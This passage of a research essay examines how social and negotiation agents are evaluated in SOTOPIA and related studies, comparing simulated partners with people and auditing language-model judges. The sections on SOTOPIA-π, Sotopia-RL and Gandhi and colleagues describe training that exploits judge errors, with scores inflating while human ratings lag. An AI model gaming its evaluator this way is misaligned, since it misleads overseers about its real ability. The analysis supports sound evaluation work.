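The judge scored people 1.3 points higher than GPT-4 when both were talking to people, a statistically significant difference. Human raters put that gap at 0.8 points, which is not significant. They did find a significant difference of about 1.3 points between GPT-4 and the people it was talking to.

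Each of these averages seems to come from only 20 scores. The judge gives whole numbers, and every average is a multiple of 0.05, as the average of 20 whole numbers must be. With 40 scores, about half of the averages should fall between those multiples. A difference of a few tenths, such as that between 5.95 and 6.15, therefore means little.

The bargaining transcripts suggest one reason for GPT-4's lower scores. In one scenario, a seller lists a phone at $650 and the buyer's target is $454. GPT-4 sometimes opened at exactly $454, so any concession took the price above its target. A person with the same goal opened at $400, pointing out that the phone had no warranty and that there was no way to be sure it was new. The seller in that conversation, apparently GPT-4, had just offered $620 and mentioned that this was slightly above its target price, so the buyer could tell it would take less.

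Some later models also have trouble concealing their limits. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a seller could go as low as $225,000, and people opened near $230,000 and settled there, in the middle of the possible range. Every model buyer opened at $225,000. That is the best price a buyer could get, although the paper calls opening there a failure to assert value. The weakness seems to be in the model sellers, several of which disclosed their lowest price early.

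### The pairing without a number

Replacing GPT-4 with a person shows whether people are better at the task, but not whether simulation gives an inaccurate measure of GPT-4's performance. Testing that requires comparing GPT-4's scores on these tasks when its partner is a person and when its partner is a model. The SOTOPIA study reports GPT-4's score with people, 4.85, but not its score with a model.

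The appendix shows how GPT-4 scored when paired with itself on the hard tasks, but only in a heatmap, where darker colours mean better scores. Neither the text nor the tables give a number. GPT-4's published average of 7.62 can't be used instead, because it covers all 450 tasks and four different partner models. Most of the drop from 7.62 to 4.85 could come from the harder tasks.

Even an exact number from the heatmap would probably be too low, because Zhou and colleagues picked the tasks partly for GPT-4's poor scores on them, and some of those scores will have been low by chance. A fair comparison would need new conversations between two copies of GPT-4 on the same 20 tasks.

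Later work on SOTOPIA has mostly not filled this gap, because it again uses models as partners. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) and *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) both test their trained agents against a copy of the agent and against GPT-4o.

### The same agent with simulated users and with people

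Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, tested the same agent with simulated and human partners. They ran 2,000 simulated conversations in a newer version of SOTOPIA, with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the user, and then recruited 290 people to take the simulated user's place.

The agent's interests only partly matched the user's. In two scenarios it was a hiring manager who negotiated a salary and a start date with a job candidate. In the other three it had a motive to conceal something. In one, it was a shop's sales agent who knew that a mid-priced laptop would suit the customer but whose goal was to sell a more expensive one. In another, it had a reason to play down travel restrictions during a disease outbreak, and in the third, to hide that two potential business contacts had little in common.

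Both hiring scenarios used points. In the version that the researchers call high-stakes, every point the candidate gained cost the manager a point, and any deal gave the two sides 8,400 points in total. In the low-stakes version, the starting date was worth up to 2,400 points to the manager but only 800 to the candidate, so both could gain from a trade:

| Low-stakes deal | Candidate | Manager |
|---|---|---|
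| $110,000, starting June 1 | 3,800 | 3,000 |
| $115,000, starting August 1 | 4,500 | 3,900 |

The simulations followed a *factorial design*, in which researchers run every combination of the conditions they want to study. This lets them estimate the effect of one condition across all the others. Cohen and colleagues varied three things:

- the scenario, with five versions
- the simulated user's personality, with high or low extraversion combined with high or low agreeableness
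- the agent's transparency, warmth, expertise, adaptability and theory of mind, meaning its ability to work out what the user believes and wants.

High *transparency* meant that the user sometimes saw the agent's private reasoning about what to say next. The researchers controlled the other four attributes through the agent's instructions. They started with an agent that was high on all five attributes and lowered one at a time.

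The paper describes five scenarios, five agent settings and four personalities, with ten conversations for each combination, which makes 1,000 conversations, not 2,000. The researchers most likely ran every combination twice, once with the agent's reasoning visible and once with it hidden, since they mention studying how transparency interacts with the other attributes.

### How the causal graph works

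To compare the two sets of conversations, Cohen and colleagues used a program called CausalNex to draw a *causal graph*. Each point in the graph is a variable, such as the agent's transparency or the number of points scored, and each arrow is an estimated effect of one variable on another. The method treats every variable as a weighted sum of the variables that point to it:

variable j = (sum over i of weight from i to j × variable i) + noise

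The program looks for the weights that best fit the data without letting the arrows form a loop. A positive weight from transparency to points means that transparent agents' conversations ended with more points when the other variables with arrows to points are held constant. The researchers focused on weights above 0.1 or below −0.1.

The researchers assigned the agent's attributes at random in both studies, so there is good reason to read arrows from those attributes as effects. They could also assign the simulated users' personalities, but the human participants brought their own, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire. Agreeable people may differ from others in ways that the graph leaves out, so there is less reason to read arrows from the participants' personalities as effects.

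### Personality mattered in simulation, and transparency mattered with people

In the hiring simulations, the user's personality had the largest effects. Extraverted candidates had warmer conversations, and agreeable ones ended up with fewer points. Changing the agent's attributes made little difference.

With human candidates, the order was reversed. Transparency had the strongest and most consistent effects, and personality had weaker ones. The table shows what making the agent's reasoning visible did in three of the scenarios:

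| Scenario | With simulated users | With people |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes hiring | Little effect on the outcome | Fewer points, but no fewer deals |
| Low-stakes hiring | Little effect | More points |
| Laptop sale | Lower truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit | Higher truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit |

A language model scored all of these outcomes in both studies, so a change of scorer cannot explain the differences. For the laptop sale, a developer who relied on the simulation would conclude that showing the agent's reasoning makes it less truthful, but the human study suggests the opposite. This is an error of ranking, as described in the first section.

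One possible explanation is that people act on what they read. A customer who sees the sales agent reasoning about how to sell a more expensive laptop can challenge it, and the agent may then admit that the cheaper one is fine. A simulated customer may read the same reasoning without acting on it. Cohen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In both hiring scenarios and the laptop sale, participants also rated the transparent agent as less truthful than the one that hid its reasoning, even where the model judge rated it as more truthful. Simulated users could not have revealed this, because only human participants received the survey.

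The contrast between personality and transparency does not hold in every scenario. Transparency was already the strongest influence in the laptop simulations. In the scenario called Emotion, the benefits of transparency were fairly similar in simulated and human conversations. It is hard to tell which scenario this is, because the name refers to the travel restrictions in the main text and to the business contacts in the appendix.

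### How much weight the comparison can bear

The human study could hardly have found a large effect of agreeableness, because only 25 of the 290 participants counted as low in it, including just two in one scenario. The researchers split people at the midpoint of the scale, and most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable.

Personality was also cruder in the simulations. The instructions for an introverted candidate described a tendency to avoid social interaction, appear distant and withdraw in ways that cause misunderstandings. Someone who scores just below the midpoint on a questionnaire does not behave like that in every conversation. Some of the difference between the studies may therefore come from comparing exaggerated personalities with ordinary ones.

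The groups that received each kind of agent were also small. The researchers calculated that each scenario needed 13 people with the standard agent, 13 with the agent whose reasoning was hidden, and 8 for each of the other four changes, and they recruited that total of 58 people per scenario. They intended these numbers to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). A standard comparison of two groups needs about 64 people in each group for that, and with 13 in each it would detect such an effect only about a quarter of the time.

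CausalNex does not test whether an individual arrow is statistically significant, so some of the reported effects and reversals could be due to chance. All the simulations used GPT-4o, and another model might have played the users differently. The finding that transparency mattered to people is more credible because it appeared in all five scenarios, but the direction of its effect in any one scenario is much less certain.

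*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on personality. It uses 248 recorded disputes between people who played a buyer and a seller arguing over a jersey meant for a sick nephew. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash act out the same dispute. They drew the models' personalities from the range found among the human participants, which avoids comparing extremes with ordinary people, and tested each effect for significance.

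With all three models, more agreeable speakers got significantly worse settlements. Among people, none of the five personality traits in the study predicted the settlement. People high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, and their partners were more likely to accept one, but none of the models reproduced this. The models' agreeableness effect may come partly from the setup, since the researchers made agreeable characters care more about receiving an apology. Still, the result supports Cohen and colleagues' finding that simulated personality has too much influence on how a negotiation ends.

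A likely reason is that a model keeps following its personality instructions whatever the other side does. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) argue that this is an advantage for research, because an AI negotiator can stay warm towards a hostile partner, while people change their behaviour in response to the partner, fatigue or emotion. But the same consistency makes a model a poor substitute for someone who starts out friendly and loses patience.

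### Newer models negotiate better, but not like people

GPT-4's poor performance against people in 2023 is weak evidence about current models. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on exercises from negotiation courses at an American business school, and students from those courses also took part.

Conversations between models can reach better or worse outcomes than conversations between people, depending on the model. In one exercise, pairs negotiated a job offer with several terms, where both sides can gain if they understand each other's priorities. The researchers measured how much of the greatest possible joint gain each pair achieved. Twenty-three pairs of students averaged 87%. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 96%, significantly better than the students. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80% and two of Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 75%, both significantly worse.

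The gap also depended on the software around the model. When Zhu and colleagues added steps in which the model tracked the other side's preferences and planned its next move, no model did significantly worse than the students, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90%.

GPT-5 also negotiated directly with students, completing 89 sessions about the price of a property and 55 about a job offer. It did at least as well as the trained students. These results still do not provide the comparison missing from SOTOPIA. GPT-5 played the second job-offer exercise with both models and students, but the researchers used the games against models to rank the models' skill and the games against students to see who got the larger share of the gains.

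Vaccaro and Curhan report that some studies find much in common among negotiations between people, between models, and between people and models, while others find important differences. The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), groups of people and groups of models played the same trading game for rewards and produced similar total gains. The models achieved this by proposing cautiously and accepting most offers. People asked for more, and other players rejected their proposals more often.

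Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, found an especially clear case of different behaviour producing similar results. They invited 78 people to a laboratory in Osaka to divide 100 points, either with another person or with GPT-5.4. The first player makes an offer, the second can reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first can reject that and make a final offer. With each further stage, the value of the first player's share falls to 60% of what it was, and the second player's to 40%.

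When the AI's earnings went to nobody, people accepted 86% of GPT-5.4's opening offers, and GPT-5.4 accepted 85% of people's. Judged by that number, GPT-5.4 would make an excellent simulated person. Their counteroffers were completely different:

| Second player | Average counteroffer to the first player | Kept for itself | Value after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 19 | 81 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 42 | 17 |

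GPT-5.4 almost always opened with an offer of 40. A person who rejected this and asked for 81 would end up with about 32, so they lost money by rejecting the offer even if the counteroffer succeeded. Such rejections are common in bargaining experiments, and researchers often explain them as a wish to punish an unfair offer. GPT-5.4 also rejected offers at its own expense, but then proposed giving the other side more than half. An agent that practiced bargaining against GPT-5.4 might learn that low offers are fairly safe, because the worst response is a generous counteroffer.

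### Knowing that the partner is an AI

Zhou and colleagues hid the partner's identity to compare how people and GPT-4 behaved. A company that deploys an agent will often have to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, and that can change how customers behave.

Fu and colleagues told participants whether their opponent was a person or an AI. Participants offered 41.7 points on average to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to people and 9 of 130 to the AI. But they were no more likely to reject an unfair offer from the AI than one from a person.

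In that experiment, people may have offered less to GPT-5.4 partly because they expected it to play differently. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, removed any real difference in behaviour by using only human players, though the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". The 2,234 participants divided 12 points in groups of three, and a deal needed at least two players.

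In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. When a player labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, they offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. Players labelled as AI were left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the loss came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same partners.

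An agent that behaved exactly like a skilled human negotiator could therefore get worse results once people know it is an AI. This effect can't appear in SOTOPIA's simulations, because each model's partner is presented as a fictional person, such as a 21-year-old art student. The loss may be larger or smaller in ordinary conversation, since the players in Godazgar and colleagues' study bargained by moving around a grid of possible splits, not by talking.

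Whom the AI represents may also matter. In a third version of Fu and colleagues' experiment, the AI's points could affect another participant's pay. People then accepted 98% of its unfair opening offers, up from 86%, although they did not offer it significantly more on average. Godazgar and colleagues found no clear benefit from describing the AI as acting for a person. To predict how people treat a company's negotiating agent, a simulated customer would need to account for what they think the agent is, whose money they think it is spending, and whether they are making an offer or answering one.

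### Participants who play a part

When a recruited person replaces a simulated user, the conversation still differs greatly from real use, because the person pursues a goal that the researchers wrote. The person playing the buyer in SOTOPIA did not want a phone, and the job candidates in Cohen and colleagues' study were not looking for a job.

Written goals make people easier to simulate. Each participant in the laptop scenario was told to find a cheap computer for daily use, ask whether the mid-priced model would do, and want a plain yes or no because time was short. The simulated customer received the same goal. Real customers have different needs, and many only work out what they want during the conversation. If simulated users and role-players behave alike, some of the similarity may come from the shared instructions, and it may disappear with customers who have none.

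Recruitment can add to this. Cohen and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 100 online tasks with a 99% approval rate. That is a sensible way to get reliable data, but it selects people who are used to following instructions carefully.

Role-players also have little to lose. In the high-stakes hiring scenario, they gain or lose only points, and someone playing a candidate who settles for $100,000 does not depend on that salary. A person who needs the job might accept a poor offer sooner or negotiate much harder over the salary. Role-play can't show which, so researchers don't know in which direction to correct its results.

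Some of the newer studies add real incentives. Fu and colleagues paid participants 40 yen for each point in one randomly chosen round, and Godazgar and colleagues also paid a bonus based on one round. The business students had course credit, personal feedback and a cash lottery as incentives. Payment gives people a reason to care about the score and makes it costly to turn down a deal, so Fu and colleagues could show that people give up money to reject an unfair offer. But participants are still pursuing goals that the experimenter chose to reward.

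Maintaining a relationship is harder to reward than achieving a goal. When two SOTOPIA characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each pick a few songs, while human participants tended to insist on their own choice. Zhou and colleagues count this persistence in people's favour, which fits a score that measures how fully a speaker achieved a private goal. But people who will see each other again the next day might well compromise as GPT-4 did.

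## Scores given by a language model, and how training inflates them

When two SOTOPIA characters agree to play a few songs each, a language-model judge has to decide how far each of them achieved their goal. The judge's errors matter most in training, because the agent can learn behavior that causes them. According to *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), most methods for training social agents rely on such a judge, often with SOTOPIA's scoring scheme.

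### How well the first judge agreed with people

In the original SOTOPIA study, GPT-4 acts as the judge and must restate the character's goal and analyse how far the character achieved it before giving a goal score. Under its instructions, a higher score indicates that the character is making progress, and human raters can likewise give some points for effort. A buyer who argues well but then pays too much can therefore still earn points.

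Zhou and colleagues checked the judge by sampling 200 episodes and having people score them on the same seven dimensions. The appendix gives the number as 222, including 42 with human players. They tested 235 online workers, accepted 43, and averaged the two ratings of each episode.

They then calculated the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

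| Dimension | Correlation when a model plays the character | Correlation when a person plays the character |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.22 | no figure |

The judge's goal scores agreed best with human ratings, one reason later researchers chose the goal score as a training signal. Zhou and colleagues write that agreement dropped on every other dimension when a person played the character, but their table shows that it also rose on social rules. The figure for secrets is probably missing because a correlation needs scores that vary, and in the hard episodes with human players the judge's average for secrets was 0, the best possible score, for every type of speaker. Human raters did notice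 leaks in those episodes, and gave people who talked to other people an average of −0.50.

The human raters disagreed with each other, so no judge could reach a correlation of 1 with their scores. After the researchers grouped the goal scores into five bands, the raters' agreement was 0.38, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4's correlation on goals was 0.71, much higher than Llama 2's 0.24. It stayed at 0.71 when the researchers described each part of the scale to GPT-4 in more detail.

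Correlation doesn't show whether the scores are too high. When GPT-4's score differed from the human average, it was more likely to be higher than lower. On secrets and social rules, its scores were often well above the range of scores that the human raters gave.

The judge seems to inflate goal scores more for some models than for others. Averaged over its partners, GPT-4 got 7.62 from the judge and 7.30 from people, while GPT-3.5 got 6.45 and 5.19. The averages don't cover exactly the same episodes, since people rated only a sample and skipped the weakest model. On the hard tasks with human partners, though, the judge rated GPT-4 lower than people did. So subtracting a fixed amount from each of the judge's scores would not correct them.

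### SOTOPIA-π: training on the judge's favourites

Zhou and colleagues suggested using the automatic scores as rewards in training. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, tried a simple version of this with Mistral-7B, a small open model. Their method has four steps:

1. **Write tasks.** GPT-4 turns short prompts from three collections of social norms and situations into new scenarios, each with two private goals. In one, two friends on a road trip have no food, and one wants to keep driving while the other wants to turn back. The researchers reused SOTOPIA's 40 characters but kept the training tasks separate from the test tasks. They did not check the new tasks by hand, and one of their two printed examples mixes up the characters in the second goal.
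2. **Collect episodes.** Each round of training uses 100 tasks with ten pairs of characters each, or about 1,000 episodes. For *behaviour cloning*, which means learning by imitation, GPT-4 plays both characters. For *self-reinforcement*, the agent plays both.
3. **Filter by the judge's goal score.** For self-reinforcement, the researchers keep the top 20% of episodes for each task. The filter for behaviour cloning is looser. It keeps each character's two best episodes per task, and further ones if both characters' scores are above a threshold based on the averages.
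4. **Fine-tune.** The agent learns to produce each line in the remaining episodes from what the speaker could see at that point.

The best agent went through behaviour cloning and then self-reinforcement. The researchers tested it with GPT-3.5 as its partner in 14 hard scenarios, with two pairs of characters in each. The judge and human raters scored the same 28 episodes, and the humans did not know which speaker was the trained agent. The last column below is the judge's score minus the human score.

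| Agent | Judge's goal score | Human goal score | Judge's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| After self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| After behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| After both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |

The judge's scores put the trained agent almost level with GPT-4, 0.18 points behind, but people's scores put it 0.96 points behind. The judge overrated GPT-4 by 0.64 points and the trained agent by 1.42, so it understated the gap by 0.78 points.

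The training did help, as people scored the final agent 1.40 points higher than the untrained one, but this was only about 57% of the 2.46-point gain in the language model judge's scores.

These figures are uncertain because each agent had only 28 episodes. In the human scores, the difference between the trained agent and GPT-4 is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and the improvement over the untrained model is just short of significance (p = 0.059). The judge's 0.18-point gap between the trained agent and GPT-4 was also partly luck. On a larger set of 140 hard episodes, which only the judge scored, the gap was 0.58 (5.34 for the trained agent and 5.92 for GPT-4). The growth in the judge's excess over the human scores is more convincing because it appears at every stage of training and compares two scores for the same episodes.

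### Selecting good scores also selects errors

Training can exploit a judge's errors just as it exploits a simulated partner's, even if the judge is right on average. Write each of its scores as

J = Q + E

where Q is the score that people would give and E is the judge's error. Suppose that the errors average zero and have nothing to do with Q. The episodes in the top 20% will then tend to be both better than average and overrated, so their average error is above zero.

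The correlation r between J and Q determines how much of the apparent advantage is error. If the judge scores the selected episodes d points above average, people would on average rate them only r² × d points above average. (The slope of the best straight-line prediction of Q from J is the variance of Q divided by the variance of J, which under these assumptions equals r².) At SOTOPIA's correlation of 0.71, r² is about 0.5, so if the judge rates the selected episodes 3 points above average, people would rate them about 1.5 points above. This estimate somewhat exaggerates the judge's errors, because inconsistent human ratings also lower the correlation.

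Only some of that error carries over to the agent. If the judge mis-scores an episode at random, the agent can't reproduce the error by imitating that episode. But if the judge regularly gives two extra points to conversations that end in warm agreement, the selected episodes will contain more warm agreement, and the agent will learn to produce it. The judge will then overrate the agent's new conversations too.

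SOTOPIA-π shows some signs of this. Human raters gave GPT-4 5.25 on goals when it was the agent, and gave its partner 3.64. With the trained agent instead, they gave the agent 4.29 and the partner 5.55. Training raised the agent's own score by 1.40 points over the untrained model's, and its partner's by 2.57. Wang, Yu and colleagues take the partner's improvement as a sign that more conversations ended in agreements that suited both sides, but it also suggests that the agent gave a lot away. A judge that counts any agreement as progress would overrate such an agent.

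The filter is probably not the only cause. Behaviour cloning raised the excess by 0.91 points, while self-reinforcement, which used a stricter filter, added only 0.15 when applied after behaviour cloning and 0.28 when used alone. Behaviour cloning also taught the agent to talk like GPT-4, which was the judge. A small model may learn GPT-4's style more easily than its skill, and GPT-4 may give that style higher scores.

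The excess on believability fell from 3.00 points to 1.91, although a general bias toward GPT-4's style should have raised it. The excess also fell on relationships and social rules, but rose on knowledge and financial benefits. This pattern fits better with errors specific to the goal score and closely related measures. The researchers did not train another agent on randomly chosen GPT-4 episodes, which they would have needed to separate the two causes.

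### Reinforcement learning finds the errors faster

SOTOPIA-π filtered by score only once or twice. Reinforcement learning continues for hundreds of steps, so the model has many more chances to learn whatever the judge overrates.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) show how much training can inflate these scores. They trained a small model from Alibaba to predict the next line in everyday conversations that people had written. A judge compared each prediction with the real line and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all its information. During training, the average reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model could reason before answering.

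Two people then compared the models' lines with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate:

| Model | How often people preferred its line to the real one |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5% |
| Trained on the judge's scores, with or without reasoning | 0% |
| Trained to imitate the real lines | 47.25% |
| Trained to reason in ways that make the real line more probable | 49.75% |

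The judge-trained models wrote long, overly accommodating replies, full of affirmations and extra details that few people would include when answering a simple question. A long reply is more likely to include everything in the real line, so writing one is an effective way to raise the second half of the reward.

One should expect less extreme results elsewhere, because here the judge was the same small model that the researchers were training, and the task was to predict a reply, not to achieve a goal. But this judge could see the right answer, which SOTOPIA's judge cannot. The researchers had also dropped two criteria, style and intention, because the judge agreed poorly with people on them. Training still inflated the scores on the two criteria they kept, although the judge had agreed well enough with people on those.

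### A higher correlation with a larger excess

In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to SOTOPIA itself. They had GPT-4o estimate how much each line contributed to the final result, trained a second model to predict these estimates, and used its predictions as rewards. One agent, GOAL-RL, learned only from the goal score. Their main agent also got rewards for relationships and knowledge.

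They argue that the improvement doesn't come from exploiting the judge. It held up with five different partner models and five different judges, and human raters put the agents in the same order as GPT-4o did:

| Agent | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | GPT-4o's excess | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with SOTOPIA-π's method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| GOAL-RL | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
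| Sotopia-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

GPT-4o and people rank the agents in the same order, so this evidence supports a claim about ranking. But the differences between agents are larger in GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o scored the main agent 0.97 points higher than the one trained with the older method, while people scored it 0.48 points higher. Adding the rewards for relationships and knowledge raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 points and the human score by 0.09. GPT-4o's averages match those for the complete hard set in another of the paper's tables, so people may have rated only some of the episodes GPT-4o scored. If so, the comparison between GPT-4o and people is less exact.

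The five judges' scores show that the agent didn't merely learn the quirks of GPT-4o. But if all five judges overrate friendly agreements, their scores will all show the same false improvement.

The agent with the highest correlation also has the largest excess. This is possible because correlation ignores any constant that the judge adds to every score. If people give three episodes 3, 5 and 7, and the judge gives them 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1 even though every score from the judge is two points too high. Suppose these scores come from after training, and the judge's scores matched people's exactly before it. The correlation is 1 both times, but the judge's scores show two points of improvement that people would not see.

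In SOTOPIA-π, the correlation fell from 0.76 for the untrained model to 0.58 for the final agent. The judge may have become less reliable, but correlations also tend to fall when episodes become more alike in quality, even if the judge's errors stay the same size.

### What an audit of the judge has to include

Later studies report much better agreement. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three people score 100 dialogues and compared their average ratings with the automatic scores. The correlation was 0.930 for goals and 0.946 for changes in the relationship. For the scores the system gives to single turns during training, it was 0.816 over 497 turns.

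Part of this improvement may come from asking the judge a stricter question. SocialRL's judge, a newer model called DeepSeek-V4-Flash, outputs only a yes or no on whether the agent achieved its goal. A yes requires a line in which the other speaker confirms it. The judge's instructions count friendly words without a concrete agreement as failure, so an agent can no longer earn points for effort.

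Correlation is also more informative about the overall level of the scores when they are yes or no, because a judge can be too generous only by accepting dialogues that people rejected. Suppose that people count 50 of 100 dialogues as successes, and the judge accepts those 50 and a few more. With three extra, the correlation is 0.94, and with four it is 0.92. So if the human raters also answered yes or no, a correlation of 0.93 would mean that the judge overstated the total success rate by only three or four percentage points.

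But the paper does not report which models took part in the 100 dialogues. If half the dialogues came from trained agents and included all the extra successes, the judge would overstate the trained agents' success rate by six to eight points, which is most of the improvement of about nine points that SocialRL reports. If none came from trained agents, the audit can't show how training affected the scores. Wang and colleagues also give no average scores from the human raters, so readers can't check either possibility.

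Borderline cases also matter more on a yes-or-no scale. In the paper's main example, Ethan has to get a slow board-game player, Benjamin, to speed up without offending him. With the untrained model as Ethan, Benjamin offers to limit himself to one minute and Ethan agrees, which earns a 0. With the trained model, Benjamin suggests that someone call a timer and Ethan agrees to set one, which earns a 1. The trained model did a little more, but people could reasonably disagree about whether that separates complete failure from complete success.

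An audit can detect inflation if people score the same agent's episodes from before and after training, with the same partner and tasks, and if the researchers report the averages as well as the correlation. The amount that training added is then:

inflation = (judge − people, after training) − (judge − people, before training)

For SOTOPIA-π this is 1.42 − 0.36 = 1.06 points. The difference would be zero for a judge that always scores half a point too high, which is correct because a constant excess does not distort the comparison.

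The audit also needs enough episodes. If the amount by which the judge's score exceeds the human score typically varies by about two points from its average, 28 episodes for each version of the agent give a margin of error of about 1.05 points, roughly as large as the inflation in SOTOPIA-π. With 200 episodes each, the margin falls to about 0.4. Human scoring cost $4 to $6 per episode in the original SOTOPIA study, so at that rate 400 episodes would cost about $1,600 to $2,400.

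The episodes should also be new to whoever designed the judge. In a software example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's instructions on a sample of 15 code directories until it agreed exactly with people 80% of the time. With the same instructions, exact agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. An audit of one version of an agent also does not cover the next, because an agent that trains further can find new errors in the judge's scoring.

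Some researchers avoid the judge altogether. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* trains models on team games in which the rules determine the score, so a model's words earn points only if they change the result of the game. Developers could likewise calculate each side's score in the chair sale from the final price. Most of SOTOPIA's goals, such as persuading a friend to join a trip without straining the friendship, have no such number, so a judge still has to read the conversation and score it.

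## What average scores hide and hard scenarios show

Studies that use SOTOPIA usually report one average over many scenarios. Even with an accurate judge, two agents can have the same average when one does much worse on the tasks that need skill. In the SOTOPIA-π study, the trained agent and GPT-4 tied at 7.62 on the full set of scenarios, but human raters scored the trained agent almost a point lower on the hard ones. How much we can conclude about the two agents from this gap depends partly on how researchers chose the hard tasks.

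### The selection rule

Zhou and colleagues chose SOTOPIA-hard with a formula based on scores that models had already earned. It uses the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean. For each task, the researchers estimated the best score that any model might get and the worst that the target model, GPT-4, might get:

difficulty = (highest value of mean + 3 SD for any model) − (GPT-4's mean − 3 SD)

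Estimating the extremes this way makes the result less sensitive to a single unusual episode. Both estimates are kept within the scale, so a goal score can't go above 10 or below 0. The 20 tasks with the largest gaps became SOTOPIA-hard.

Two very different tasks can have the same gap. The numbers here are invented:

| | GPT-4's mean | GPT-4's SD | GPT-4's worst estimate | Best estimate for any model | Gap |
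|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Task B | 8 | 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 10 | 8 |

In task A, GPT-4 does badly nearly every time, but another model, perhaps with a mean of 7 and an SD of 1, can do well. In task B, GPT-4 usually succeeds but sometimes fails badly. Task B would qualify even if no other model had tried it, because GPT-4's own estimated best score is 8 + 6 = 14, capped at 10. The rule therefore picks tasks on which GPT-4 is unreliable as well as tasks on which it consistently does badly.

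It also leaves out tasks that every model fails. If every model scores 2 every time, the best and worst estimates are both 2 and the gap is zero.

Some of the spread may come from GPT-4's partners. In the original experiments, GPT-4 played each task with four models, and a weak partner such as Llama 2 could ruin an episode. A task might count as hard for GPT-4 mainly because its partners varied so much in ability.

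The original rule selects the subset's scenarios only by score, but later papers sometimes describe them as chosen by theme. In *SocialRL*, Wang and colleagues write that the scenarios were selected for conflict, ambiguous intentions and subtle social norms. Many of the scenarios may have these features.

### Why papers give different sizes for the subset

The 2023 human study used 20 hard tasks, while later papers refer to 14 hard scenarios or 70 hard tasks. A task is one scenario with one pair of characters. The original 20 tasks probably came from 14 scenarios, and later researchers probably used all five character pairs for each scenario, making 70 tasks. Playing each task twice, so that each side speaks first once, gives the 140 episodes that several papers report.

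If so, the formula didn't pick 50 of the 70 tasks. Each of the 50 shares a scenario with a task it did pick, but has different characters and may be easier.

### What the tie at 7.62 conceals

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested their SOTOPIA-π agent with GPT-3.5 as its partner and GPT-4 as the judge. The last column below is a calculation from the other two:

| Agent | All 90 scenarios | 14 hard scenarios | Other 76 scenarios |
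|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 5.92 | 7.9 |
| SOTOPIA-π agent | 7.62 | 5.34 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.45 | 4.39 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 5.07 | 3.84 | 5.3 |

GPT-4 averaged 7.62 over all 450 tasks, but its average would be about 7.9 on the 380 easier tasks if it averaged 5.89 on the 70 hard ones. The 5.89 is the judge's average score for GPT-4 in the 28 hard episodes that people also rated. At that average, the hard tasks would account for about 412 of GPT-4's 3,429 total points, leaving 3,017 for the other 380 tasks. Using 5.92, the average from the larger set of 140 hard episodes, gives the same result.

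Within the overall tie, the trained agent therefore leads very slightly on the easier tasks and trails by about 0.6 points on the hard ones. Hard tasks make up only 16% of the full set, so this deficit lowers the overall average by less than 0.1 points. An agent that matched GPT-4 on the other 380 tasks and scored zero on every hard task would still average 6.7, higher than GPT-3.5.

The tie is also less exact than it looks. GPT-4's full-set scores in the SOTOPIA-π paper match those in the original SOTOPIA study on all seven dimensions, so Wang, Yu and colleagues probably copied them. In the original study, GPT-4 talked to GPT-3.5, two weaker models and one stronger model (a copy of itself). The trained agent talked only to GPT-3.5. Weaker partners lower scores, so GPT-4 might have scored above 7.62 if it had also talked only to GPT-3.5.

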